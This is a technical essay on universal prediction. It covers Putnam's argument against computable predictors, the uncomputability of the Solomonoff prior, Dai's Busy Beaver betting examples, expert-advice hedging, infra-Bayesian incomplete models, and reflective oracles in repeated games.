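The predictor gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss on the first $n$ bits is at least $n$ bits, which is no better than guessing. Yet the sequence is computable, because the recipe and the predictor together make a program that prints it. The predictor's probability for the right bit should therefore converge to 1 instead of staying at or below 1/2. Predicting with that program incurs no loss, so the predictor's regret relative to it grows by at least one bit per step.

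(Some programs can calculate a probability only to within an error, and may never find out whether it is exactly 1/2. It is enough to calculate it to within 0.01 and write down the bit that looks less likely. The predictor then gives each bit at most 0.51.)

The defeating sequence can be very simple. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over every bias of a coin gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, which is also one of the rules in Carnap's own family. With 1 standing for heads, the learner starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. That raises its probability of another 1 to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. Its probability then returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The recipe keeps alternating in this way, producing 101010 and so on. After a thousand tosses, the learner's total log loss is 1,004.7 bits.

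The learner's owner could add the alternating sequence to the hypothesis class. The enlarged learner is still computable, so the same recipe produces a new sequence that defeats it, and this happens again after every later fix.

Putnam had asked for a method that would eventually pick up any computable pattern and that a program could carry out. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap kept the second requirement and gave up the first. Putnam thought scientists could meet both by predicting with the earliest proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted, because they would then settle on any true computable law that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, building on a criticism by Kevin Kelly and others, answers that this works only because someone outside the method supplies the hypotheses. No program can list all the computable laws and nothing else, so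 a supply that never missed one would itself be uncomputable. A Bayesian who can add other people's proposals to the hypothesis class gets the same benefit.

So either science will always miss some computable patterns, or no program could do what scientists do. Sterkenburg finds both possibilities dubious. The first seems easier to accept, since we may never encounter the sequence that defeats a method.

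### Solomonoff's way out

The same recipe shows why no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior $M$. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains the argument. If a program could calculate $M$, the recipe would produce a computable sequence whose first $t$ bits have a prior probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the prior gives every computable sequence some positive weight $w$, so the first $t$ bits must have a probability of at least $w$ for every $t$. If $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, the first 1,001 bits would need a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$ and at most $2^{-1001}$, which is impossible.

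Solomonoff and Levin avoided this problem by requiring less than full computability. To estimate $M(x)$, a computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of $\ell$ bits has printed $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$ and never exceeds it. Putnam's recipe cannot use these totals, because a total that is 0.3 now may later pass one half. The prior belongs to the class of all laws that a program can approach from below, and it does at least as well as every other member up to a constant factor, whereas the class of computable laws has no such member. The drawback is that the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing.

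A predictor also needs the probability of the next bit given the earlier ones, which is a ratio such as $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both $M(x1)$ and $M(x)$ rise as the calculation goes on, so the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach these predictions from below.

- Write down 1s until the rising estimate for yet another 1 passes one half. This must happen eventually, because "1 forever" is a computable sequence and the Solomonoff predictor learns it.
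- Write a 0.
- Go back to writing 1s until the estimate passes one half again, write another 0, and repeat forever.

The result is a computable sequence on which the predictor infinitely often assigns probability less than 1/2 to the actual next bit. This contradicts the predictor's convergence on every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist. Putnam's original argument had much the same form.

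The predictions are still computable in the limit, since some program's estimates converge on them. But accepting every predictor of this kind as a legitimate method doesn't yield a best one. These are exactly the predictors that a computer with a halting oracle could calculate, so Putnam's recipe can run on that computer. For each such predictor, it prints a sequence that another one predicts correctly at every step, while the first never assigns the right bit a probability above 1/2. A stronger oracle allows more predictors, but the recipe can use that oracle too. Sterkenburg shows that one of the two arguments rules out a best predictor at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, the standard ranking of problems by how strong an oracle they need. He concludes that no definition gives a universal prediction method.

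Adjusting the prior can make it even harder to calculate. *Normalising* it scales up the probabilities of the next 0 and the next 1 so that they add to 1, while keeping their ratio. Leike and Hutter show that the normalised prior is computable in the limit. But if we instead remove every program that stops printing, the result is not computable even in the limit for some universal computers.

Anyone using the predictor has to stop improving the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Defenders of the prior often say that the choice of universal computer stops mattering with enough data, but that defence is not available for the versions a person could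 run.

### Berry's paradox

Putnam's argument starts from a predictor that some machine can run. Dai proposed a version in 2009 that needs only a definition of the predictor. His version resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has twelve words and seems to name the number.

Let $P$ be any exactly defined prior over the whole numbers, and let $N$ be the mugger's number, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$. Let $x$ be the smallest number with $P(x) < 1/N$. Such a number must exist, because at most $N$ numbers can have a probability of $1/N$ or more. Given the definition of $P$, $x$ has a one-line description. A prior that favours numbers with short descriptions should therefore give $x$ a reasonable weight, but $P$ gives it almost none. Dai concluded that any attempt at a truly universal prior must fail.

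Demski wondered whether this depended on the assumption that short descriptions deserve high probabilities. Dai's second version drops that assumption and defines a new prior from $P$. For each $n$, the new prior gives probability $1/3^n$ to the smallest number to which $P$ gives less than $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n)$, and it follows a scaled-down $P$ everywhere else. The ratio between the new prior's probabilities and $P$'s is unbounded, so no constant bounds $P$'s regret against it. Defining the new prior requires a language that can refer to $P$, one step richer than the language used to define $P$. Demski suspected that a prior meant to cover every level would not be well defined. Dai replied that there would still be an easy way to refute any particular candidate.

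The argument applies to the Solomonoff prior, but its practical effect there seems small. Let $x$ be the smallest number to which that prior gives less than $2^{-1000}$. By the same counting, $x$ is at most $2^{1000}$, so it has at most about 1,000 binary digits. The predictor would lose a little over 1,000 bits on them, about what it would lose on coin tosses. So giving $x$ "almost no weight" here amounts to treating its digits as random. Knowing the one-line definition would help only someone who could calculate the prior, because no program of 1,000 bits or fewer prints $x$.

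### Wrong at every step, by very little

Two weeks later in the same discussion, Dai described a contest between the Solomonoff predictor and the rule "always guess 0". A being with a hypercomputer chooses the bits. It simulates the predictor and always picks the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor never guesses right. Whenever the predictor guesses 1, the bit is 0 and the simple rule is right. This happens infinitely often, because the bit is 1 whenever the predictor guesses 0, and a long enough run of 1s would lead it to guess 1. The simple rule's lead therefore grows without limit.

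Yudkowsky objected to the scoring. He argued that the regret bound holds for this sequence too under log loss, so the predictor's probabilities must approach 50% even though it is wrong every time.

Suppose a normalised mixture gives weight $2^{-20}$ to the hypothesis of a fair coin, and an adversary always picks the bit that the mixture thinks less likely. At step $t$ the mixture gives the wrong bit a probability of $\tfrac12 + e_t$ and the right one $\tfrac12 - e_t$. Its log loss is

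$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac12 - e_t\right) = 1 - \log_2(1-2e_t) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{2e_t}{\ln 2}$$

The coin loses exactly 1 bit per step, so everything above 1 is regret, and the total regret is at most 20 bits. Hence

$$\sum_t \frac{2e_t}{\ln 2} \le 20 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_t e_t \le 10\ln 2 \approx 6.9$$

If we add up how far the mixture's probability for the wrong bit exceeds one half at each step, the total stays below 7, however long the sequence is. The table shows how often the mixture could reach various levels of confidence if it were wrong every time.

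| Probability given to the wrong bit | Extra log loss each time | Most times it can give this much or more |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.64 bits | 3 |
| 90% | 2.32 bits | 8 |
| 60% | 0.322 bits | 62 |
| 51% | 0.0291 bits | 686 |
| 50.1% | 0.00289 bits | 6,924 |

Over a million steps, the mixture gives the wrong bit an average probability of at most 0.500007. Its log loss is at most 1,000,020 bits, compared with 1,000,000 for the coin. If a tie counts as a mistake, the mixture makes a million mistakes, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500,000.

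How much this matters depends on whether another predictor could have done better. If the mixture is small enough to run on a laptop, its defeating sequence is computable, and the program that prints the sequence has no log loss. The 20-bit bound doesn't cover that program because it is not in the class. No such program exists for the Solomonoff predictor. The Solomonoff predictor loses at least $n$ bits on the first $n$ bits of its defeating sequence, and a computable predictor of weight $2^{-50}$ can do at most 50 bits better, so it must lose at least $n-50$. The sequence is therefore about as unpredictable as coin tosses to every computable predictor. Even always guessing 0 is right only about half the time in the long run, because if zeros were more common by some fixed proportion, the lead of a predictor that gave 0 a suitably higher probability would grow without limit.

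Yudkowsky therefore accepted that an environment could make the predictor decide badly even while its beliefs stayed nearly as good as any computable rival's. He imagined doors hiding either a lady or a tiger, with the tiger always behind the door that a given decision procedure will choose. Almost any other procedure would do better, including "always take the door on the right". He thought such a setup needed an adversary smarter than the agent, and asked for a more natural case.

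### Bets on Busy Beaver numbers

Dai's answer used the *Busy Beaver numbers*. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps a Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. As Aaronson notes in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* (2021), the numbers grow faster than any function a program can compute, because anyone who could compute numbers that large could solve the halting problem.

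The sequence consists of runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with a 0 after each run. The first three 0s come in rounds 2, 9 and 117, and the next comes after BB(8) more 1s. In each round, a player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays $2^{-100}$ (about $8\times10^{-31}$) whatever the bit is.

A player who always bets on 0 has earned 3 after 117 rounds, while one who always bets on 1 has earned about $10^{-28}$. But the next run of 1s is so long that its tiny payments add up to more than the prize for the 0 that ends it, and every later run widens the gap. No computable strategy can keep profiting from the zeros. To profit from one, it would have to make fewer than $2^{100}$ wrong bets on 0 before reaching it. Its bets on 0 would in effect list candidates for the next Busy Beaver number, and the strategy plus 100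 more bits would pick out the right one. That is far too little information to determine large numbers in the Busy Beaver sequence. Dai allows for gains from lucky guesses at the start.

The Solomonoff bettor maximises its expected payoff, so it bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. After BB($2^n$) has passed, some later rounds are very easy to describe, such as the one that would make the new run twice as long as the last, or the square of its length. Dai argued that the bettor gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$ in any round that takes fewer than 100 bits to describe given the earlier runs. It therefore bets on 0 in all those rounds and loses, because the next Busy Beaver number is not that easy to describe. In the round where the run does end, it bets on 1. So "always bet on 1" should beat it by an unlimited total, even without an adversary choosing the sequence.

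The regret bound doesn't rule this out. Every computable predictor loses many bits at each real 0, and more at the later zeros than at the early ones, but a wrong bet at a probability just above $2^{-100}$ adds almost nothing to the log loss.

However, the argument doesn't establish that the Solomonoff bettor's loss is unlimited. Each wrong bet loses so little that falling behind by one unit takes $2^{100}$ of them, and the bettor probably starts about three units ahead, since on any ordinary universal computer it would bet on 0 in the early rounds and win. To lose without limit, it has to keep making the same kinds of mistake in run after run. But each new run is evidence that no run is exactly twice as long as the last, and the bettor could learn this pattern. Suppose a learner gave a run ending at exactly twice the previous length a probability of $1/(k+2)$ after $k$ runs without such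 an ending. It would stop betting on that round after about $2^{100}$ runs, having lost about one unit on it in total. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits, so on Dai's account only finitely many rules pick out the tempting rounds. If the predictor eventually learned to ignore them all, its total loss would be finite.

A Solomonoff predictor may never learn some patterns. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the rest are hard to predict. On at least one of these sequences, the unnormalised Solomonoff prior's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. This gives a rigorous example of unlimited loss in a game where, in each even-numbered round, the player chooses between a sure payment of $q$ and a bet that pays 1 if the bit repeats. For a suitable $q$ below 1, the Solomonoff bettor takes the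 sure payment infinitely often, and each time gets $1-q$ less than a player who always bets on a repeat. But the theorem only shows that such a sequence exists, and Yudkowsky had asked for a natural case. Dai's claim about the Busy Beaver sequence may well be true, but the argument given for it does not prove it.

Dai expected another objection, that the bettor's losing rounds become too rare to matter, and offered a slower sequence. Each run length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier lengths. Dai noted that a length could exceed the one before by at most $2^{101}$, but no length can even reach $2^{101}$, because there are too few programs of up to 100 bits to describe every smaller number. With the same payoffs, the example fails. "Always bet on 0" earns 1 in every run, while "always bet on 1" earns more only if the run has at least $2^{100}$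 rounds, which would require about half of those programs to print different numbers. If one in a thousand does, the run lengths are at most about $2^{91}$, and "always bet on 1" earns about a five-hundredth of a unit per run.

Raising the threshold from 100 bits to 200 without changing the payoffs would fix this. But then all the run lengths would fall within one fixed range, which would make it easier for the predictor to learn that betting on an early end is a mistake.

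### Reasoning with numbers nobody can compute

Dai had a more general reason for thinking that a person could outperform the Solomonoff bettor. Suppose someone believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). They can't work out BB(100) or BB(101), but they can prove that BB(101) is larger, so they know the bet is worth more than one unit. In this way, a computable decision maker can act on probabilities that no program can calculate.

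Yudkowsky repeated that no computable agent could have decisively better beliefs than Solomonoff's mixture, and asked what kind of decision problem could let such an agent make decisively better decisions. Demski suggested that Dai's reasoner was using incompletely specified probabilities, about which it could prove some facts and not others. Dai granted that such a reasoner often could not prove which of two choices was better, and he had no theory of what it should do then.

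In the Busy Beaver game, the person also knows how the bits are chosen, while the predictor sees only the bits. Someone without that knowledge could still have played "always bet on 1", which is about as short as a strategy can be. An agent could find this strategy by tracking how much different strategies earn, without understanding why it works.

### What hedged bets repair

Researchers in *prediction with expert advice* study this kind of record keeping. The agent lists some strategies, or experts, and gives each a starting weight. In every round, it divides its stake among the bets in proportion to the weights of the strategies that recommend them. It then multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that strategy's loss in the round, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Bayes' rule does the same with log loss, but here the loss can be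 whatever the agent cares about, such as mistakes or missed payoffs.

The total weight after $T$ rounds is at least the remaining weight of any one strategy, $w e^{-\eta L}$, where $w$ is its starting weight and $L$ its total loss. A standard inequality says that the logarithm of the total weight falls in each round by at least $\eta$ times the agent's own loss, minus $\eta^2/8$. Putting the two together gives

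$$L_{\text{agent}} - L \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

For a strategy of weight $2^{-20}$ and a million rounds, the best choice of $\eta$ is about 0.0105, which makes the right-hand side about 2,633. If "always 0" and "always 1" each have that weight, the agent's total loss is at most about 502,633 on any sequence, even one an adversary designed against it. The mixture that always backed the likelier bit lost a million. The agent loses less because it splits its stake, so when the weights are nearly balanced, it loses only about half a unit whichever bit the adversary picks.

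An agent can also hedge using the mixture's own probabilities. Suppose it bets only the difference between them, $2e_t$, on the likelier bit at even odds. An adversary who makes it wrong every time then wins at most 14 units in total, because the $e_t$ add up to less than 7. Splitting the whole stake between the two bits in proportion to their probabilities also works against that adversary, limiting the total loss to 500,007 units in a million rounds, but it is wasteful on other sequences. If a coin lands heads three times in four, an agent that has learned the bias would lose 37.5% of its stakes by splitting them, but only 25% by always betting on heads.

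The expert-advice guarantee is weaker than the one for log loss because the regret it allows grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Sterkenburg mentions that Vladimir Vovk's *aggregating algorithm* extends the Bayesian mixture and its optimality to other scoring rules. But no method can hold the regret to a constant when the score is the number of mistakes. On a million fair coin tosses, every method makes 500,000 mistakes on average, while whichever of "always heads" and "always tails" turns out better makes about 400 fewer on average.

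Hedging gives only limited help with Dai's bets. With "always bet on 1" on the list at weight $2^{-20}$, the bound guarantees that the agent's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In the Busy Beaver game, the Solomonoff bettor's average shortfall already does that, because its wrong bets become so rare. The guarantee would matter more in the slower game, if the predictor kept losing a fixed fraction of a unit per round. Even there, it guarantees nothing for about the first $10^{61}$ rounds, because until then the regret that the bound permits is more than everything "always bet on 1" could have earned.

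Putnam's recipe still works against the hedging agent if that agent is computable. Someone can run the agent each round and choose as the next bit whichever one it staked less on, so the agent loses at least half of its stake every round. The strategy that wins every round is also computable, but it is not on the agent's list.

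## A world in which only some events follow a rule

Putnam's recipe makes every bit of a sequence hard to predict. In a more predictable world, some events might follow a simple rule while the rest follow none. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, but the odd-numbered bits come from a process with no computable law. No computable law then fits the whole sequence, so the truth is outside Solomonoff's class, but an observer would still soon notice that the even-numbered bits are all 0.

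Many practical problems have this form. A program that learns to read handwriting receives an image, then the correct letter, then another image, and so on. The images people produce may not follow a simple law, or even a computable one. But a simple rule may connect each image to its letter, and the program only has to predict the letters.

### Whether the Solomonoff predictor learns the zeros

The regret bound does not settle whether Solomonoff's predictor learns that the even bits are always 0. Its class includes the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is a fair coin toss, which loses 500,000 bits on the first million terms. The predictor's total loss can exceed that by at most a fixed amount. But the odd bits may be partly predictable even though no computable law fits them exactly. If the predictor lost only 400,000 bits on the odd terms, the bound would still allow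 it to lose another 100,000 on the even ones.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the normalised predictor, whose probabilities for the next 0 and the next 1 add up to 1, does learn the zeros. Their theorem covers any computable rule that may abstain on some bits but is right whenever it predicts. If the rule predicts infinitely often, the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the correct value of the predicted bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

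The proof depends on how hard it is to break a rule at one particular place. A program that prints zeros in the first 999,999 even places and a 1 in the next must encode where the change comes. Lattimore and colleagues cut off each program's output at its first violation of the rule. The violation then marks the end of the output, so these programs have no more weight, up to a constant factor, than programs that print the same string and then halt. Along any infinite sequence, the halting programs' share of the prior's weight shrinks to zero.

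The unnormalised predictor has a weakness because a program can stop printing without encoding where, for example by waiting for something that never happens. One program that exploits this fixes a whole number, say 100, and builds a string bit by bit. It computes rising estimates of the Solomonoff prior until the estimate for one of the string's two possible continuations passes $2^{-100}$, then appends the other bit and repeats. Each step discards at least $2^{-100}$ of the prior probability, so the program appends at most $2^{100}$ bits and then waits forever.

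Neither continuation of the finished string has a prior probability above $2^{-100}$. But the string itself is fairly probable, because a short program prints it, consisting of the procedure and the number 100. If that program takes 64 bits, the predictor's probability that any bit at all comes next is at most

$$\frac{2\times 2^{-100}}{2^{-64}} = 2^{-35}$$

or about one in 34 billion. The rest of the probability goes to programs that have stopped.

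Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger numbers into an endless sequence on which the predictor repeatedly becomes nearly certain that no more bits are coming. Writing each bit of this sequence twice gives the sequence mentioned earlier, on which the unnormalised predictor never becomes certain of the repeated bits. Inserting a 0 after each bit instead of a copy has the same effect, so for some choices of the odd-numbered bits, the unnormalised predictor never becomes certain of the zeros.

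This failure is mild because the missing probability does not go to the wrong bit. The unnormalised probability that an even bit is 1 is never higher than the normalised one, so it also converges to zero. An agent that always predicts the more probable bit will, from some point on, predict every even bit correctly.

The positive result gives no rate of convergence, and it does not cover rules that are only probably right, such as "each even bit is 0 with probability 90%". The rule must also decide in finite time whether to abstain. "Predict 1 if program $n$ halts, and otherwise abstain" doesn't qualify, because no program can always determine when to abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules.

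### Hypotheses that leave things open

A learner with a small hypothesis class can fail to learn the part of the data that follows a rule. Suppose it has just two hypotheses. The "zeros" hypothesis makes every even bit 0 and gives each odd bit a 99% chance of being 1, while the "coin" hypothesis treats every bit as a fair toss. In the actual data, the even bits are all 0 and half of the odd bits are 1. The zeros hypothesis has an average log loss of 3.33 bits per pair, nearly all of it from odd bits that are 0, and the coin hypothesis has a loss of 2. After 20 pairs, the odds favour the coin hypothesis by about 100 million to one, so the learner gives the next even bit a 50% chance of being 1. It rejects a correct rule for the even bits because the only hypothesis containing that rule predicts the odd bits badly.

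*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) avoids this by letting a hypothesis state the rule without guessing the other events. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The model "even bits are 0" contains every distribution that makes the even bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities it gives the odd ones. The model is true as long as the set contains the true process.

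Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true process. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing whatever those models leave open. The forecasts also become reliable further ahead. For example, the probability the forecaster assigns to the even bit being 0 a hundred pairs later converges to 1.

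The method works like a betting market in which the forecaster's probabilities are the prices. Each model has gamblers who bet against forecasts that conflict with it. If the forecaster gives the next even bit a 30% chance of being 1, a gambler can pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 0. When the model is true, the bit is always 0, so every such ticket makes 30 cents. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers together cannot make a net profit, and this limits how much any one gambler can win. If this gambler's limit were $20, the forecaster could make the same mistake at most 66 times. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but Kosoy does not consider how long calculating them would take.

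An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. Suppose a sensor with three possible readings gives one of them uniformly at random 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. The probability distributions that meet this condition form a convex set, which the forecaster can learn without any theory of the process being measured.

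### Preparing for the worst case

When a hypothesis is a set of distributions, an action's expected reward can differ from one distribution to another. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, evaluates actions by their worst case. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote under the pseudonym Diffractor, describes an agent that finds the lowest expected reward each plan could have under the hypothesis and chooses the plan for which this is highest. Appel calls whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

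Suppose that in each round an agent can bet either that the odd bit will be 1, which pays 1 if correct, or that the even bit will be 0, which pays 0.3 if correct. If the agent knows only that the even bits are 0 and plans for the worst case, it bets on the even bit, because a bet on the odd bit could lose every time. This guarantees 0.3 per round even if an adversary chooses the odd bits. But if each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 1, the agent gives up an average of 0.6 per round.

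It can recover most of this if its class also contains the hypothesis that each odd bit has at least an 80% chance of being 1. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret over $T$ rounds as

$$T\,V - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad V = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis $M$ allows after action $a$, and $V$ is the best reward that $M$ guarantees. Several hypotheses may be true at once. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about the highest reward that any of them guarantees. In the example, the agent earns at least 0.8 per round in the long run, and it still gets about 0.3 if an adversary chooses the odd bits.

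So how much the agent loses by being cautious depends on its hypothesis class. A commenter on Diffractor's introduction asks about a meteor that might strike at any time. If a single hypothesis leaves open whether the meteor strikes, the agent will plan for the strike. It might spend its time on "tearful goodbyes", since these keep some value if everyone is about to die. Diffractor replies that the agent can instead put 95% of its prior on a hypothesis without the meteor and 5% on one in which anything can happen. It then averages the worst cases under the two hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

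Suppose work is worth 1 normally and 0 if the meteor strikes, while goodbyes are worth 0.1 either way. Under a single hypothesis that allows both outcomes, work scores 0 and goodbyes score 0.1. With the weights, work scores 0.95 and goodbyes score 0.1. This answers the objection as long as the agent can assign weights to the possibilities it fears, but we use sets because sometimes it can't.

Bayes' rule needs a replacement too. In another of Diffractor's examples, the agent sees a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In the Copy environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse environment, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

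| Plan | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to always say "tails". Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen sees a worst case of 0 for either answer, so it has no reason to keep to the plan. To stay consistent, it must remember how much its plan would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. Adding these amounts to what it can still gain gives the figures in the table again. This is why an infra-Bayesian hypothesis includes extra numbers as well as a set of distributions.

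### How fast such an agent can learn

The regret bounds so far are mostly for *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's outcome. Kosoy (2024) introduced a version with sets of distributions in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and gave a learner for hypotheses made of linear constraints. Its regret after $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and as the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy (2025) reduced the square to the first power and, for tasks with many steps per episode, improved the rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the improved rate lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

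Those results do not include a fast way to calculate the actions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner for a special case that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. A simple version of the learner plays one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a set of outcomes that it treats as possible, which starts small and grows whenever an average falls outside it. It then chooses the action whose worst outcome in the set is best. The learner does not need to discover options that the adversary never uses.

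The full version has a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. But Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones. So for most kinds of incomplete hypothesis, the guarantee describes what an agent could learn with unlimited computing time.

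Leaving outcomes open can also slow learning. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers hypotheses that allow several outcomes without giving them probabilities, as the laws of mechanics do for a car whose driver could do anything. A good prediction must include what happens and nothing the true hypothesis rules out.

Suppose one of 1,000 lamps is always on, but the learner doesn't know which, and the others may be on or off. A learner that predicts "on" for each lamp until it has seen that lamp off can make 999 mistakes, and an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make that many. With 1,000 hypotheses that each fixed every outcome, a good learner would make at most nine. More generally, the number of mistakes over $N$ predictions can stay bounded, grow as about $\sqrt{N}$, or grow in proportion to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. The $\sqrt{N}$ rate does not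 occur when every hypothesis fixes every outcome.

### An agent smaller than its world

Uncomputable odd bits are an unusual reason for a learner to need incomplete hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant treat uncomputable worlds as only "an illustrative case". They mainly object that AIXI is far bigger than any environment it learns about, whereas a real agent is part of its environment. A complete description of that environment would have to include the agent and everything the agent stores, including the description itself. Even without self-reference, a computer with a terabyte of memory cannot store an exact record of two others like it unless their contents follow a pattern.

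Agents are limited by computation as well as storage. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unable to work out what follows from them. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, so an agent that cannot calculate this probability for the true law does not know how much credence to give that law.

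An agent can know that unsupported objects fall, or that even-numbered bits are 0, without modelling the rest of the world. This is the best argument for incomplete models, and it applies even in a fully computable world. The regret bounds still assume that some set in the class contains the truth, but a small agent is much more likely to meet that requirement if its hypotheses can leave things out.

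The requirement is hardest to meet when the world contains other agents that are also learning. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road while the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. No map that shows a single definite route can be right, however much memory the mapmaker has.

### Players who model each other

Game theorists met this difficulty too. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in an endlessly repeated game approaches a *Nash equilibrium* if the players give positive prior weight to one another's actual strategies and each plays as well as its beliefs allow. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that lets players meet the condition on prior weight. The class must contain the players' best strategies, whatever prior they have over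 it.

Small classes can meet this condition. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". For any prior over these strategies, a best strategy has the same form. But if the class also includes *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the class.

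Making the class larger doesn't solve this by itself. The best response to a mixture of all computable strategies is generally not computable, so if two players reason this way, each is outside the other's hypothesis class. Giving both a halting oracle leaves the same problem, because a machine with the oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has it.

A *reflective oracle* is a device that machines can consult about other machines that consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) first defined such oracles and proved that they exist. Given a machine and a number $p$, the oracle must answer "yes" if the machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$ and "no" if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

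The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below one half, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "yes". If $q$ is above one half, the oracle should always have answered "no". The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, and then the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time.

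Some machines never answer, which leaves some probability unassigned, the same problem that weakened the unnormalised Solomonoff predictor. The oracle's replies divide this missing probability among the possible outputs, so every machine defines a complete probability distribution. Leike and colleagues show that the random replies also hide enough information that the oracle can't be used to decide whether a machine halts. One reflective oracle is computable in the limit.

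The class that solves the problem consists of every strategy that a machine with coin flips and the oracle can carry out. A player in this class can find the probability of another player's next move by asking the oracle about different values of $p$ and narrowing the range. It can also ask which of two actions has the higher expected reward, and the oracle answers at random if they are equal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent with such a class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

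The 2016 work suggested that reflective oracles would meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a mixture of all the strategies in the class, and this mixture is itself in the class. Bayesian players who use it to predict one another come close to equilibrium play in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player shows heads half the time at equilibrium.

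If the players don't know the rules of the game, a Bayesian player may never try the actions that would reveal its mistakes, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Both papers therefore use *Thompson sampling* for unknown games. The player picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Players who do this converge to an approximate equilibrium.

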